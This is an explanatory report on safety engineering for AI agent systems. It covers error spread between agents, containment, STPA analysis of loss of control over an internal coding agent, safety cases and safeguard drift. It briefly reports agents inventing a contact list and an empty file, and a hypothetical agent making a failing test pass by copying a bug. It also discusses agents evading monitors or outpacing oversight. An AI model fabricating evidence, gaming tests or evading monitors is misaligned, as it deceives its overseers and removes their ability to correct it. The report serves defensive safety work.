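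*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. It reports that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate extra work from the agents' records, not extra failures. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents. The amplification figures also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other factors. The independent agents never exchanged messages, so errors could not have spread between them. Performance depended more on the type of task. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than single agents on financial analysis, while every kind of team did at least 39% worse on a planning game.

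How agents are connected affects how fast errors spread among them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted an epidemic model to records of agents working together. In this model, the reproduction number R rises with the rate at which agents adopt errors and with how densely they are connected, and falls with the rate at which they recover. Errors quickly reached nearly all the agents in groups that were highly connected or built around a hub, and accumulated more slowly in decentralised groups. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of deliberate attacks, likewise found that a few agents caused most of the spread.

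The average number of connections can understate how easily a fault spreads. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) examined 33,105 changes that coding agents had proposed to 2,731 public software projects. Two changes counted as connected if they were open at the same time and altered the same file. A change had 2.6 connections on average, but a change reached through a connection had about 108 others, because a fault is more likely to reach changes with many connections. Thirteen projects contained 42.5% of the changes, and in a random network with the same distribution of connections as any of them, a fault would keep spreading if it crossed just one connection in twenty.

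Russo measured the routes along which a fault could spread, but not whether any fault did. Some of these routes may matter little. In the most connected project, 96% of the connections ran through documentation and files that control automated testing. One company's coding agent wrote nearly all the changes in the thirteen projects, so the result may not hold for other agents.

### Taxonomies and a case of a missing list

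Other work classifies possible failures without measuring how often they occur. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) derives risks from imagined scenarios about a power grid and social welfare. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how problems such as misplaced trust and loss of skill might reinforce each other, and leaves testing to future research. Such classifications can suggest which faults to inject but cannot provide a value for R.

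*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, also offers a framework, but supports it with cases and experiments. It cites an experiment by Barrak in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure and later agents corrected few earlier errors. This fits the argument in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output where a person might question it.

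In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people during AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to find the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents treated the file as evidence that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error spread even though the agents ran on different companies' models. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, might have prevented this.

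### Limits, checkpoints and fallbacks for agents

These findings suggest where to apply the older containment measures. Limiting an agent's permissions to its task works like dividing a system into compartments. For example, a staffing agent needs to read the number of occupied beds but not to change a patient's medicines. Software that the agent cannot alter should enforce these limits, because the agent might not reliably follow an instruction to respect them.

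An agent that can create other agents needs a limit on what they inherit. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) defines R as the average number of new agents that receive authority to act for each agent that already has it. If each agent with authority creates five helpers and each helper has a 10% chance of receiving authority, R is 0.5 and the expected total is two agents with authority, including the first. This mathematical result holds only if the software withholds authority from the other helpers.

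Spending and action limits, like rate limits, should apply to the whole group of agents as well as to each one, because a thousand agents can do a lot of damage while each stays within its own limit. Reid and colleagues also recommend that agents pass information to each other in fixed fields instead of free text. A pharmacy agent that receives an empty "discharged by" field can stop and ask, whereas a fluent summary might hide the gap.

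Operators can return a system to a checkpoint, which is a saved state, but rollback is harder when other agents have already used the faulty work. Russo describes a hypothetical case in which one agent changes a billing program so that it wrongly leaves out the last day of each period. A second agent's test then fails, so it makes the test pass by leaving out the last day in its own code too. Undoing the first change no longer fixes the program. Operators therefore need a record of what each agent read, as well as what it wrote, to find everything that depends on the mistake.

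Agents can make many actions reversible by working on drafts. For example, the cancellation of a night shift could take effect only after an hour, during which a manager can reverse it. Actions that can't be undone by restoring a checkpoint, such as giving a patient a drug, need a check beforehand.

Finally, the hospital needs a way to work without AI. If nurses can sort only half the usual number of patients by hand, the plan has to include sending the others elsewhere or calling in more staff. Operators should restart the agents in small groups, because several thousand resuming at once and trying to clear the backlog could overload the records system, much as EC2's management software overloaded itself.

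### Systems with no safe state

All this is easier if the system has a safe state, in which it can remain without causing harm. A train can stop at a red signal, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land. A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it has shut down, and inadequate cooling after shutdown led to the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Keeping every setting fixed can also be unsafe, as the English reactor accident showed.

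In such systems, engineers have to keep the essential function going while the rest fails. They can provide a simpler, independent backup and enough reserves, such as batteries or stored water, to last until people can take over. For the same reason, switching off an AI agent may not be safe. If an agent is switched off after stopping a patient's old drug but before starting the new one, the patient is left without either. Its designers could require it to prepare the new drug before stopping the old one, or have a simple program complete the change if the agent stops.

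A hospital should give AI agents a job only if the equipment can run safely by itself until staff take over. Suppose agents adjust the drug pumps on a ward, and staff need five minutes to notice a failure and twenty more to take control by hand. The pumps must then run safely by themselves for at least twenty-five minutes. The hospital must also allow for every ward whose agents could fail at the same time, because a team that can take over one ward in twenty minutes may need hours to take over ten.

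## Finding hazards by mapping who controls what

A recovery plan covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. A hospital that allows its staff twenty-five minutes to take over the drug pumps has planned for AI agents that stop working, but perhaps not for agents that keep working with the wrong weight for a patient. Engineers use hazard analysis to find such dangers before they cause an accident. Engineers using older methods look mainly for parts that might break, while those using Leveson's method, STPA, look for commands that might be unsafe and why someone might give them.

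### Methods that start from broken parts

Failure mode and effects analysis begins with a list of components. For each one, engineers write down how it might fail and what that would do to the rest of the system. For a drug pump, they might note that a worn motor could deliver too little of the drug and a stuck valve could deliver too much.

A fault tree starts from the other end, with an unwanted event such as an overdose. Engineers break the event into its possible causes, and then break those down until they reach individual faults. If an overdose requires both a stuck valve (a probability of one in a thousand) and a dead alarm (one in a hundred), engineers multiply these to get a probability of one in a hundred thousand. As with redundant servers, this figure is right only if the two faults have no shared cause.

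Both methods suit equipment whose parts wear out in known ways, but some accidents have other causes. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, argues that fault trees miss flawed requirements, harmful interactions between components, and software errors. In the English reactor accident, for example, engineers could have checked every part and found it sound. They could add a branch to the tree for a flawed requirement, but the method does not prompt them to, and they would have no failure rate to enter for it.

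An aircraft accident shows the same gap. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing, and they are dangerous in the air. Thomas (2017), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, describes how the software of an Airbus A320 kept the reversers locked until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground, based on at least 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. When one aircraft landed in unusual conditions, the software kept the reversers locked and prevented the pilots from overriding it. The reversers deployed nine seconds after touchdown, too late to keep the aircraft from running off the runway and catching fire.

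### Safety as a control problem

Leveson developed her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in the early 2000s. According to STAMP, an accident happens when a system's controls do not keep it within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken.

The model describes a system as a set of control loops. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on some process and receives feedback about it. A nurse who sets the rate of a drug pump is a controller, the setting is her control action, and the pump's display gives her feedback. She also needs a picture of what the pump and the patient are doing, which Leveson calls a process model. A program's process model consists of the values it stores. Loops can sit on top of each other. For example, a ward manager controls how many nurses are on duty, and a regulator sets rules for the hospital.

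Many accidents begin with a wrong process model. The A320's software registered the plane as in flight when it was on the runway, and the operators at Three Mile Island thought a circuit was too full when it was draining.

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have adopted STAMP. In a 2024 USENIX article, Falzone and Treynor Sloss of Google write that a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a model of that process and a way to observe it. Leveson took these four conditions from the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby. A 2021 outage at Google shows what can happen when feedback is wrong or missing.

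Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021, the rightsizer received incorrect figures for a critical service and calculated a new quota far below what the service was really using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody about it. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

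The rightsizer's calculation was correct for the figures it received. Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain that engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program adjusted quotas, and much less to how it received usage data. They often find this imbalance. The waiting period was a safeguard that gave no feedback, so people had time to act but no reason to. An engineer looking only for the faulty part might have corrected the usage figures without adding feedback to the waiting period.

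Google's system was in a hazardous state for weeks before anything went wrong for users. One advantage of looking for hazards instead of individual faults is that a hazard may last long enough for people to find it and restore the system to safety, while a fault can cause a failure within seconds.

### Four steps for a coding agent

Analysts use STPA to apply STAMP before an accident and a companion method, CAST, to investigate one afterwards. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write and change the company's own software. They assumed the company already had safeguards such as automated monitoring, human code review and limits on the agent's access. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit,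 reverse or halt the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

In the first step, analysts list the losses that the people responsible for the system consider unacceptable, then identify the hazards that could lead to them. Carlucci and colleagues list six losses, including the theft of intellectual property and the loss of human control over a company's code and infrastructure, and eight hazards. In one hazard, the safeguards do not match what the model can do. In another, the agent works faster than the company can detect a problem and intervene. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint that the design must satisfy. For the hazard of the fast agent, the constraint is that oversight must be faster than the agent. A further constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway, such as slowing the agent until its reviewers catch up.

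In step 2, the analysts draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who controls what. This one has three controllers. A safety and security team oversees a software engineer and the agent, the engineer gives the agent tasks and permissions, and the agent changes the code. Downward arrows represent control actions, and upward arrows represent feedback. A missing upward arrow is already a finding, because it means a controller cannot see the effects of its commands.

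**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** Whether a command is safe depends on the circumstances, so analysts check each command for four ways it could lead to a hazard. This table lists them for the command to stop the agent.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The safety team does not stop an agent that is producing harmful output |
| Someone gives it wrongly | The team stops an agent that is working normally |
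| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The team stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The team pauses the agent, but lets it resume before anyone has fixed the problem |

Carlucci and colleagues give the first three examples. They give none of the fourth kind, which concerns how long a command lasts, and duration matters more for a pause than for a command that ends the agent's work at once. The second example can cause harm because stopping an agent halfway through a change can leave the software in a broken state. After a few false alarms, people may also become slower to use or obey the command.

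In the fourth and final step, analysts develop **loss scenarios**, which describe how each unsafe control action could come about. They follow the control loop and consider four possibilities: the controller decides badly despite correct feedback, the feedback is wrong or late, the command does not reach the process, or the process does not respond as expected. They also consider how a correct command could fail to prevent the hazard. For example, an engineer might stop the wrong copy of the agent, or the stop command might arrive after automated systems have already used the harmful code.

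Carlucci and colleagues used an AI language model to generate about 250 scenarios and a separate copy of the model to group them into about 30 types. They checked the output themselves but acknowledge that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered. The two copies could have missed the same hazards, just as the voting programs misjudged the same triangles. Human checkers would find it especially hard to notice a hazard that both copies missed, because it would not appear in the output they were checking.

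### A stop command that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues single out the case where the command to stop an agent arrives after the damage is done. They describe two ways this can happen without anything breaking. In one, the safety team correctly sees the need to stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the other, a warning waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team.

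The effect of such a delay is simple to calculate:

actions before the stop = actions per minute × delay in minutes.

Suppose an agent takes six actions a minute, such as editing a file or running a program.

| Delay | Actions by one agent | Actions by a hundred agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 600 |
| 30 minutes | 180 | 18,000 |
| 60 minutes | 360 | 36,000 |
| 8 hours | 2,880 | 288,000 |

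Real delays can be about this long. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert suggests a violation of a critical security boundary, the company expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could work for an hour after the concern surfaces, taking 360 actions at the hypothetical rate.

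The situation in the last row of the table can also arise in practice. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, the review delay was about 30 minutes, measured from when the agent finished its task. Some tasks take hours or a whole day. If an agent goes wrong in the first minute of an eight-hour task, a review within half an hour of the end gives little protection.

Dividing the delay into parts shows where a company can save the most time. Reducing the time the stop command takes from one minute to one second would prevent about six actions. Pausing the agent when the alert arrives, and investigating afterwards, would prevent 180. However, every false alarm would then stop work for up to half an hour, and the company would need a way to pause agents without leaving changes half finished.

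A safeguard can also weaken without anyone changing it. If the next model works twice as fast, an hour's delay allows 720 actions instead of 360. A company that tested its stop procedure with the old model would have to test it again.

If one action in a hundred is irreversible, an hour's delay in monitoring allows between three and four irreversible actions on average. The company could hold these actions until a person approves them. None would then happen without approval, however slow the monitoring was, as long as the sorting software recognised every irreversible action. For actions that are not held, a rate limit reduces the damage in the same proportion as faster monitoring does.

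### Duties without a named owner

STPA requires analysts to know who gives each command. Carlucci and colleagues used a related method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), to find out what AI companies have said publicly about this. Engineers apply STECA to early descriptions of a system. The researchers combined the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other company documents and current laws to describe a generic AI developer. Then they checked whether each duty in this description had a controller, a means of control and a source of feedback.

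They found about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents contain a lot of information about monitoring, access controls and code review, and most of the gaps there concern quantities, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the amount of code. The documents contain much less about who sets the policies and who coordinates the safeguards.

Four duties have no named owner in the public documents:

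- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, so outsiders should be able to check who is responsible for them. The documents also describe tools that enforce limits on the agent, but do not identify who writes the rules for those tools. Reviewers check changes to the code one at a time, so a long series of small exceptions may make the rules too loose without anyone noticing. Carlucci and colleagues examine this kind of gradual change with another method, FRAM.

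They also found an imbalance of authority. The documents identify a senior safety officer who can expand deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but nobody with a matching power to reduce it. However, the paper's own table of duties says the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The clearer gap is in the power to pull back a model that people are already using. A company would need that power in an emergency, when employees have come to depend on the model and it takes more actions with each hour of argument.

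Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company could have an owner for each of these duties without naming one in its public documents, so their results show what outsiders cannot verify. They suggest that companies either disclose the missing details or explain why the arrangement works without them. Under their proposal, companies would give sensitive operating data only to a designated auditor and publish summaries for everyone else.

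The analysis also depends on judgement. Other analysts could draw the boundaries of the system differently and find different hazards. The control structure is very simple, with one box for a safety team that in a real company might be several departments. The analysis also does not rank the hazards, for lack of data on how often each problem occurs or how much harm it would do. A manager with a limited budget would need such a ranking, since fixing 50 gaps in an arbitrary order could leave the most dangerous ones until last. A company could produce this ranking from its own records of incidents, alerts and reviews.

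Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the risks numerically, as other researchers have done for cyberattacks. They decided against it because there is no agreed way to divide a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of models' tendency to cause a loss of control. Invented probabilities would probably not have made the findings more useful.

### Whether STPA finds more

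Supporters of STPA say it finds hazards that older methods miss. Much of the evidence comes from people who already use the method. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google used STPA to analyse some of its most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to losses, with each analysis taking a few engineer-weeks. Engineers dealt with these scenarios through quick fixes and longer-term redesign. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not report how many of the scenarios a team using fault trees would have found in the same time.

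In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a scenario from an earlier sketch of a safety argument for controlling AI agents. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and recommended it as a complement to existing practices such as testing a model's capabilities. His comparison supports using a systematic method, but not necessarily STPA, because a good fault tree might also improve on an unstructured analysis.

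In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon examined how readily analysts can apply STPA to AI systems, including those based on machine learning, and what the method offers the people who use it. They argue that separate reviews of the model, the development team and the users can miss hazards that arise between them. This is a good reason to try STPA on AI, but a method can be easy to apply without finding more hazards than other methods. A fair comparison would have two equally skilled teams analyze the same system for the same number of hours, each using a different method, and then compare their lists of hazards with the incidents of the following years.

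The method also takes skill. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that just drawing the control structure leads many developers to notice missing feedback, but that Google's trainers found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful one in a two-day workshop. The hardest part was choosing the right level of detail, because too much makes the diagram as unmanageable as the software it represents, and too little leaves out the important commands. In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two Google engineers describe STPA as driven by people and say that Google is adapting it to make it more practical for commercial software.

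The most convincing argument for using STPA on AI agents is that it covers commands and feedback, which capability tests leave out. A company can learn from a capability test that a model is able to damage its software, but not that its safety team would take an hour to respond. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a company has good reason to use both.

### From hazards to a safety case

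A list of hazards does not establish that a system is safe. In some industries, developers must also present a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The definition used by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) also covers training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise includes decisions to develop a system, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk.

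Hazard analysis gives a safety case its structure. For each hazard, the developer states a constraint, claims that the system satisfies it and presents evidence. Suppose a company claims that its coding agents can take no more than ten irreversible actions, on average, before someone stops them. Its evidence might be timed drills in which the safety team took an hour to stop them. At the rates used earlier, one agent would take three or four such actions in that hour, so the claim would hold. A hundred agents would take about 360, so the claim would be false. The safety case therefore depends on the context, including how many agents are running.

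Reviewers also need to check whether several claims rest on the same evidence. For example, a company might argue that training has made its model unlikely to cause harm, and that monitoring would catch any harm it did attempt. If the evidence for both claims comes from tests that the model can recognise as tests, one mistake could undermine both lines of defence.

Rare problems make the evidence harder to gather. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer points out that a problem may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to occur in use. If a model behaves dangerously once in 10,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 3,000 tasks has a 74% chance of never seeing the dangerous behavior. Over a million tasks in use, it would occur about a hundred times.

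One objection in the same discussion is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may look for reasons to believe it instead of assessing the risk objectively. The Therac-25's safety analysis gave a probability of one in a hundred billion without explaining it, which shows that a safety document can sound certain and prove little. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Both views could be right, since writing an argument may improve a researcher's understanding while the deadline distorts the conclusion.

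OpenAI proposed a version of this practice on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and "frontier" refers to the most capable models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

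The proposed documentation covers how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company confines and monitors the model. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, invalidates the argument.

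These proposals address several of the problems that Carlucci and colleagues describe. The dissent assigns someone to argue against the case, which may reduce wishful thinking. The veto rule specifies who can say no, and the automatic pause keeps a slow response from giving the model more time to act. However, the senior leaders all work for a company that gains from finishing the run, so their vetoes are less independent than they look. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the deployment of models inside or outside the company. Carlucci and colleagues had found that nobody had clear authority to pull back a model in internal deployment.

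In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about arguments that depend on a complete list of risks. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This fits Leveson's approach, because a blocked attempt reveals a hazard before it causes a loss.

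By November, OpenAI had begun to apply the idea more widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that the company has also engaged four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

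## How safety margins erode in ordinary work

A safety case describes a system at one moment. After a company accepts it, people keep adjusting how they work, so the safeguards may no longer match the description. Drift is the gradual loss of safety margin through many small adjustments, each reasonable on its own. It is hard to notice because nothing breaks, and it can weaken several safeguards at once if they are all under the same pressure.

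### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The best-known model of drift, from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), represents work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first puts the organisation out of business, crossing the second gives people more work than they will accept, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

No instruction covers every detail of a job, so people have some freedom inside this space to try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push the work away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. People can see costs in the accounts and feel their own workload, but they may not see the safety boundary until they have crossed it.

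Suppose nurses are meant to see, within 15 minutes, every patient the triage tool ranks as minor. On a busy night it takes them 25 minutes, and nobody comes to harm. After a few such nights, 25 minutes is normal. A manager sees that the department is coping and removes one nurse from the shift. The delay grows to 40 minutes, though nobody has decided that a 40-minute wait is safe.

Rasmussen argues that defence in depth makes the boundary even harder to see. If one safeguard lapses while the others hold, nothing visible happens, so people have no reason to restore it. How far one person can safely go also depends on what others have already done. His example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had all reduced the ship's stability. Managers had also moved the ship to the Zeebrugge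 route and put its crew under time pressure, and the crew had changed how they docked. The people behind these decisions worked in different departments and companies, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

This also affects how investigators assign blame. Rasmussen points out that people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following them exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule. But if the safety margin was already gone, someone else might have triggered the accident later even if that person had made no mistake.

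Rasmussen doubts that wider margins are enough, because people adapt to them and use them up. Safety campaigns counter the other pressures only while they last. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. His evidence comes mostly from accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Like the investigations Perrow criticised, it leaves out companies that had no accident, so the model can explain how drift can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it ends in disaster.

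### Challenger and the damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals failed to contain hot gas. Each joint had two rubber O-rings so that the secondary ring would hold if the primary one leaked.

Gas had got past the primary O-ring on several earlier flights. Each time the secondary ring held, and NASA waived its O-ring requirements instead of stopping to redesign the joint, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. Because the secondary ring held, the damage looked less serious than it was.

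In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the shuttle's launch to a disastrous mistake, not to misconduct. She calls the process behind it the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from the expected standard as normal. Her later chapter *System Effects* explains why the warnings did not look like warnings at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so routine that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each time they judged the damage acceptable, that decision became part of the evidence for the next one.

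NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its standards drifted on ambiguous problems, which did not seem to justify a delay.

Challenger launched at 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any earlier launch. According to the Commission's findings, reprinted by the Los Angeles Times (1986), heat had damaged O-rings on only four of the 21 earlier flights launched at 61°F or above, but on every earlier flight launched at a lower temperature. An engineer who looked only at the flights with damage could miss this pattern, because some of them had launched in warm weather.

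The Presidential Commission and Vaughan disagree about what the decision-makers knew. The Commission found that they were unaware of the recent O-ring problems and of the contractor's initial advice not to launch below 53°F, and that they would probably have waited if they had known all the facts. Vaughan says that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but that senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers to judge how serious it was. A formal review before each flight was open to all and designed to challenge such judgements, but in practice it approved them because it relied on the same analysis.

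The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's account. After Challenger, NASA had replaced managers, begun recording every anomaly and given engineers a larger part in the reviews. Yet it came to accept damage from falling foam much as it had accepted damage to the O-rings. The test is imperfect, however, because NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority the Commission had recommended. Vaughan also worked for the board that investigated Columbia, and the board used her earlier research to compare the two accidents, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

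### How FRAM models everyday work

If drift consists of reasonable adjustments, a search for faults and violations will miss much of it. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) instead examines how people normally get work done. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, argues that good and bad outcomes arise in much the same way. People never have quite enough time or information, so they make approximate adjustments. These nearly always work, but sometimes several coincide and amplify each other. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with small, well-timed pushes that make a swing go higher.

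Analysts begin by listing functions, which are the things that people, organisations or machines do to achieve a result, such as Hollnagel's example "to triage a patient". They can describe each function using up to six aspects.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example: to triage a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it transforms | A patient comes to the desk |
| Output | The result | A place in the queue |
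| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | A clerk has registered the patient |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | A nurse's time |
| Control | What regulates it | The rules for overruling the tool |
| Time | Limits on when or how long | A rank within ten minutes |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one provides an aspect of the other. For example, the clerk's registration is a precondition for triage. Analysts then estimate how much each function varies, look for ways the variations could combine, and recommend how to dampen the harmful ones or encourage the useful ones.

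Suppose the hospital's rules ensure that a nurse notices within 20 minutes when a waiting patient gets worse. On busy nights, the clerk registers patients in batches, so the tool uses readings that are up to 20 minutes old. The nurses also check the waiting room every 40 minutes instead of every 20. Either habit alone raises the longest delay to 40 minutes, and the two together raise it to 60. If a patient with internal bleeding needs attention within 45 minutes, either habit alone is safe, but together they can delay help too long.

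An analyst would not find this in the hospital's procedures, which describe what Hollnagel calls work as imagined. FRAM is mainly about work as done, so analysts need to watch people work or learn from those who do the job. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, has published guidance on the method in *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024). Hollnagel claims that FRAM, unlike other methods, has no built-in model of how accidents happen. This seems too strong, because it rests on the substantial assumption that success and failure have the same sources.

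### Four ways a coding agent's safeguards could drift

Carlucci and colleagues, who used STPA to look for unsafe commands around a company's internal coding agent, also applied FRAM to the agent. Their model has four main activities: a developer gives the agent a task, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring system examines the agent's work. They then asked what could happen if several of these activities varied at once, each within acceptable limits, and identified four patterns.

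In a pattern called correlated control drift, all the safeguards loosen together. Exceptions to the access rules accumulate, staff remove alert rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. These changes all reduce the safety margin because they respond to the same pressures, such as the need for speed and growing trust in the agent. Their combined effect can be much larger than that of any single change. If three independent checks each go from missing 10% of dangerous errors to missing 20%, the share that gets past all three rises eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%.

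A new model can create a gap in monitoring overnight, because the monitoring system was tuned to the old model's behaviour and may miss the new model's mistakes. This could happen if a company lets its staff use the new model before it has finished testing the model or updating the monitors.

Agent-written code can also become the standard for judging later code, because the agent reads the existing code before each task and then adds to it. Suppose it habitually records a missing temperature as normal and writes tests that expect this. After a few months, both the tests and the surrounding code will follow that choice, and a new program that handles missing temperatures properly will fail the tests.

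Finally, reviewers may rely too heavily on the agent's explanation of its work. The explanation comes with the code, so reviewers tend to check whether the code fits the explanation instead of forming their own view. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects even careful reviewers with enough time. A company could test the claim by having some reviewers read the code before the explanation.

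These patterns are hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues modelled work as imagined, using public documents, and have not confirmed that any of the patterns occurs in practice. As with STPA, they used a language model to suggest candidates, and they discarded two that did not hold up. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so the analysis does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

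### One company's experience of doubling its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides field evidence on part of this problem. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which others can review before someone merges it into the shared version. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

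| Measure | Before | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle. The share of requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. People still approved about half of all requests without a comment, so the decline in human review came almost entirely from reviews with comments. If the growth in requests and the rise in this share are both measured from early 2025, the number of requests that no person reviewed grew about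 ninefold.

This resembles the part of correlated control drift in which the amount of code outgrows the capacity to review it. But the study did not cover access rules or alerts, so it cannot show that several safeguards loosened together. It also provides little evidence that reviewers approve AI-written code with little scrutiny. Compared with other requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written requests were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

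Other studies differ on how much review AI-assisted code receives. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than those from humans, although requests from all five were merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests produced by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

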